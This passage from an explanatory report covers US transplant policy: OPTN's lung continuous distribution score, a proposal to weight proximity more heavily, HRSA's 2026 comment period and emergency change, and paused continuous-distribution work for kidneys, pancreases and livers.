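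The board reasoned that lungs should be easier to offer in the required order if the candidates at the top of the list are nearer and at fewer hospitals. Even a fair score is of limited use if the people who allocate organs don't follow it. In *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the proposal it put out for comment, OPTN concedes that the change will not completely solve the problem. One employee of a transplant institution, who had at first been more critical, wrote that giving more weight to closeness might reduce the incentive to keep candidates waiting until they were extremely ill. The employee also expected that deaths on the waiting list might rise at first, and remained concerned that type O candidates were waiting longer than others.

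HRSA (2026) invited comments until 3 July 2026. The emergency change expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

### Kidneys, pancreases and livers

Concern about out-of-order allocation has also delayed the plans for other organs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency told OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had corrected the problem. The notice does not name the organs, but the plans for kidneys, pancreases and livers were still in development. By January 2026 a working group had drafted a definition of an "offer", a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, and ways to improve compliance. The group was still at work in March (OPTN, 2026).

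The late-2026 headlines on HRSA's transplant news page do not mention a restart. Lungs therefore appear to be the only organs the United States allocates by composite score, while kidney policy still uses ordered classes.
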